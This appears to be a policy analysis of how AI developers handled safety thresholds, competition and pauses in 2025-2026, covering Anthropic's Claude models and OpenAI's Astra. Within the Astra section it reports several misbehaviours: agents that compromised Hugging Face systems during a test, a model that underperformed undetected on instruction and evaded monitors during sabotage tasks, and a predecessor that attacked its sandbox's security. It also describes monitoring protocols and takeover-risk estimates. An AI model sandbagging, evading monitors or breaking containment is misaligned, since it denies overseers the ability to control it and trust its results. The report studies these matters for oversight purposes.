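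Suppose instead that the developer releases its model to everyone because its customers are about to leave for a rival. The company's lost sales would not be a comparable loss to society. Commercial pressure might make the managers' decision easier to understand without making it right. It would not amount to duress under the Model Penal Code either, because that defence requires force or the threat of force against a person.

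Under the code, a person who was reckless in bringing about an emergency can't use the defence of choosing the lesser evil against a charge that requires only recklessness. A developer that helped start a race, knowing where it might lead, would therefore have trouble citing the race as its excuse. A company that joined late and pressed for common limits would have a better case.

### What coordination would change

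If the five developers decided together, none of them could treat the others' risk as background. For misuse, they would be choosing between a total risk of 0.99 per cent and whatever lower figure they could agree on. They might not have to withdraw their models, but they would need better safeguards than a lone developer would. A lone developer could stay within the 0.2 per cent limit if attackers got round its safeguards one time in five, but each of five developers could allow only about one success in 23.

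Partial agreement helps much less against misuse than against accidents. If three of the five companies withdrew, the remaining two would still leave a misuse risk of 0.84 per cent, whereas the total accident risk would fall by about three-fifths. An agreement among some companies, or within one country, therefore does more to prevent a loss of control than to keep dangerous help from a determined attacker.

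Coordination would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. OpenAI said its September 2026 pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If everyone had paused, OpenAI would have lost time but few customers to rivals. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division all said that month that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan noted that the industry's proposals depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation (2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

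On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. As Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, a developer still has to guess what its rivals will do.

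The AI Futures Project proposes rules that an auditor could check. Companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their computation to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving little for building more capable models. The government might instead bar them from using any model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. The project would prefer a direct cap on each company's risk, estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees. It admits that such estimates are subjective and that companies would press the assessors for low ones.

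The proposal's illustrative cap on risk, which it calls "enormously high", averages about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the combined chance of a permanent AI takeover would reach about 40 per cent in 17 months, compared with an assumed 75 per cent if companies developed AI at full speed. The cap is based on how far the United States could reduce the risk while staying ahead of a China that did not regulate adequately. This applies the competition argument to countries instead of companies. Under the proposal, the United States could respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and relax the cap if China sped up.

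## What companies did when a model reached a line

Competition gives a developer a reason to continue when its model crosses a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whether to continue several times between May 2025 and November 2026, and each time they published some account of what they knew and what they held back.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the safeguards of its third safety level, although it had not shown that the model needed them. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on making biological weapons. The model's measured uplift of 2.53 times was below the company's cut-off, but too close to rule out the third level. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as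 over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise, so it had to add the safeguards or withhold the model.

Anthropic had the safeguards ready and did not announce a pause. Classifiers, smaller models that monitored conversations in real time, blocked help with weapons. Tighter security, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, made the weights harder to steal. If Opus 4 was in fact below the threshold, Anthropic used some computation unnecessarily and wrongly blocked some users' questions.

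Obsolete accused Anthropic of retreating from earlier promises. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for its fourth level before it trained any model that needed the third, but it later dropped that promise. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, it also narrowed the third level's security standard, which no longer required protection against staff who had, or could ask for, continuing access to systems that handle the weights. The narrowing resembles what the hypothetical company Dogwood did, except that Anthropic weakened the required response instead of moving the trigger. Few companies could have met the wider standard, but the timing makes it look as though Anthropic changed it for the sake of the launch.

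Anthropic never established exactly where its models stood. In April 2026, the company still found it "hard to be confident" whether the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the policy's first weapons threshold. It applied the classifiers anyway and explained that it may analyse a threshold in less detail when the safeguards are already in place, which is sensible because a wrong answer then does little harm.

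### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to only a small number of partners, mainly so they could find and repair software flaws before attackers did. This was the company's most conspicuous act of restraint, and it was not based on a threshold. Anthropic's testers had found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because the company had demonstrated this ability, there was little doubt about the hazard.

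None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, and the company noted that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe low for the dangers the policy does cover. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. If Anthropic had looked only at its thresholds, it could have released Mythos Preview with its usual filters.

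Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* called Anthropic's model the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of a general worry about what it might do. Anthropic had much better grounds. Mowshowitz expected that a general release would have given attackers ways into almost all the world's software.

The restriction did not apply to Anthropic's own staff. They had begun using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. It was Anthropic's first such review. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which removed the commitment to pause, also took effect on 24 February. No public evidence shows that the two decisions were connected, but when Anthropic dropped the commitment, it already had a much more capable model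 than any it had released.

Mythos Preview also showed that one threshold was worded too broadly to be useful. The policy's second weapons threshold then covered any model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, to develop new weapons. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, this model and many others had already crossed it, because they made such teams more productive in general. But it said the threshold was meant to cover help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and judged that Mythos Preview fell short of that. It said it would probably rewrite the threshold, and had done so by August. Readers have only Anthropic's account of what the original wording meant.

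*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* accuses the company of breaking its policy in another way. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, the policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model affects the risk. If the accusation is right, Anthropic broke one of the few commitments that outsiders can check by comparing dates. Whether it met the deadline depends partly on when Mythos counts as deployed.

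The public waited nine weeks for a comparable model, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It belonged to the same class but passed some requests to a weaker model. The company has since offered its best models in two versions, deciding who can use each one instead of whether to release the model at all. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has added classifiers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar arrangement for the next pair, with broad access to Fable and stricter controls on Mythos.

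### OpenAI's Astra

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest level, Critical, which no earlier model had reached. It had concluded this only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release.

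By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra found and used two zero-days while taking it. Astra, working with experts, also broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. The definition of Critical requires such ability against "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether these results met it.

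It is harder to say what the threshold led OpenAI to pause, because another event had already forced it to act. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company restored a limited form of this work fairly quickly.

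OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules stopped on 7 August. Much of that work was still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

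Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it described the pause as following the incident and as a chance to strengthen its training systems. The finding about Astra more clearly led OpenAI to pause work on that model and add monitoring. OpenAI had not designated any model involved in the incident as Critical, so its top cyber threshold would not have prevented the incident.

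OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. In practice it stopped some work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Four days after restarting the large run, it announced in one post that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It therefore never publicly described Astra as both Critical and inadequately protected. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a possibility in August instead of waiting for proof. But it could control when the formal halt began, because it decided when the evidence was sufficient.

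The weeks of delay produced better safeguards. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by almost four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. But Astra is also more capable, and if each successful trick were about five times as likely to lead to a serious attack, that would cancel out the improvement. In addition to refusals, OpenAI used classifiers and watched accounts for signs of abuse.

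OpenAI made a lasting change to how it monitors models at work. Detectors now check the internal activity of advanced models and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computation as the activity it monitors.

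On 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Most users got access, but OpenAI at first limited the model's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to add more security specialists later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. It could underperform without being noticed when testers told it to, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

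OpenAI stressed that Astra hid its behaviour mainly when told to, but the finding still weakens some of the reassuring results. In a simulated hacking test with tempting opportunities to cheat, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of trials and Astra never did. That is good evidence that Astra behaved better, unless it detected that it was being tested, and its reasoning had become a less reliable way to tell whether it had.

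During the pause, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also decided to change its framework to cover training as well as release. This was reasonable, because the incident happened during a test, before OpenAI faced any decision about release.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic found it harder to judge whether its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In April 2026, it concluded that Mythos Preview had not, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In July, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5. The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private version's figures to calculate a factor of 1.97.

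An estimate of 1.97 is too close to 2 to show whether the true figure is above or below it. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, there would be about a 44 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. How much of the acceleration was caused by automation also matters, and is even harder to measure. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the line by mid-July.

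Anthropic next addressed the threshold in risk disclosures to investors, which it had to make because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

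In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, a doubling that the company expects counts as well as one it observes, and a forecast about future models need not be true of the current one.

It makes sense to count expectations because a faster trend shows up in test results only after the research that caused it, so a company that waited for proof would act too late. Counting a forecast works like a safety buffer below a trigger. But outsiders can't examine this forecast as they could past results. Zinner notes that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other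 developers.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Besides the logging and security research in its policy, the company aimed to have its internal testers attack its safeguards more effectively than everyone in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find faults. These measures could be valuable, but two days after the filing the company was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

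The filing also shows how a threshold can conflict with a business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first version as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's strategy and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic's business goal was a development that its safety policy treated as a danger. Mowshowitz also concluded that the company would not slow down on its own.

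### What Anthropic delayed in November

A month later, Anthropic did delay some of its work on its own. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in one essay, including a six-week delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei dates the delay "from November to January". Some news reports confused the delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

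*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports this delay correctly. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers a separate pause in releases. Amodei described four restrictions in all.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, until January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
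| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | To meet the standard it thinks more capable models need |
| Full use of one frontier model by its staff | No length given | More testing, monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on its successors | 14 days after training | A trial of a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that its next models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. No published threshold triggered the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said there had been no security incident or credible concern about one. Anthropic did not publish the standard, so outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether the company has met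 it. If Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress by then, it will extend the delay.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. The first reader's objection is serious because a company can postpone one stage of its work without using less computation overall. Anthropic could answer it by letting an auditor compare the old schedule with the new one.

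*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to work on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior leaders in that area. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside the company with access similar to employees'.

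Investors did not seem to fear the cost of the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. Critics had been pressing Anthropic for weeks. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei repeated his defence that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards for everyone. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are far too low.

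### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei also asked Congress to impose rules on the whole industry. In June, Anthropic (2026) had wanted governments to make developers test their most capable models, work with external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added limits on speed. The essay sets out five principles:

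1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance.
5. The government would control the overall pace of development.

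For the fourth principle, Amodei suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next. If each generation takes 120 days and research stops during the wait, this would make each cycle 50 to 75 per cent longer, while the 14 days that Anthropic is trying would add about 12 per cent. The real effect would be smaller in both cases because researchers could keep working with older models. Anthropic's version is therefore more useful for testing the procedure than for slowing development.

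For the fifth principle, the government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was needed. The second option is close to the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind competitors too and leave the decision to someone else. It would answer the competition argument within the United States if the thresholds were clear enough to enforce.

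Amodei opposed stopping AI development altogether, calling that "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz, though critical of much of the essay, agreed with both points. With that liability, a developer that passed every required test would still have to answer for a danger it knew about and the tests did not cover.

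### Whether the lines changed behaviour

Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The line therefore changed what the company did, but the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to give up a launch.

The two hacking cases allow a rough comparison. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks and could have released Mythos Preview without breaking a promise, but it kept models of that class from the public for nine weeks. A company evidently doesn't need a threshold to hold back a model whose danger is obvious. OpenAI did have a threshold, and it released Astra 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's framework gave outsiders more to examine, because the company had to name the level it feared, say whether the model had reached it, and state that its safeguards were sufficient.

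OpenAI's threshold probably affected more than the timing of Astra's release, although its effects are hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI released Astra with stronger refusals and closer monitoring than Sol. The extra requirements it placed specifically on Astra from 7 August are the best evidence that the threshold itself mattered.

The automated-research threshold has so far mainly changed what Anthropic discloses. It led the company to measure its own acceleration and make a public admission it might otherwise have avoided, and it gave METR something definite to dispute. The 14-day wait addresses the same danger and began within weeks of that admission, but Anthropic presented it as an experiment in voluntary regulation, not as a requirement of the threshold. The company had also revised the threshold in July, four months before saying it had met it.

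In all these cases the developer either had safeguards ready or expected to have them within weeks or months. None has yet had to shelve a valuable model indefinitely for lack of adequate safeguards while its rivals continued. Anthropic's pause on general releases has no end date and comes closest, but on 30 November the company still expected to improve its classifiers and resume.
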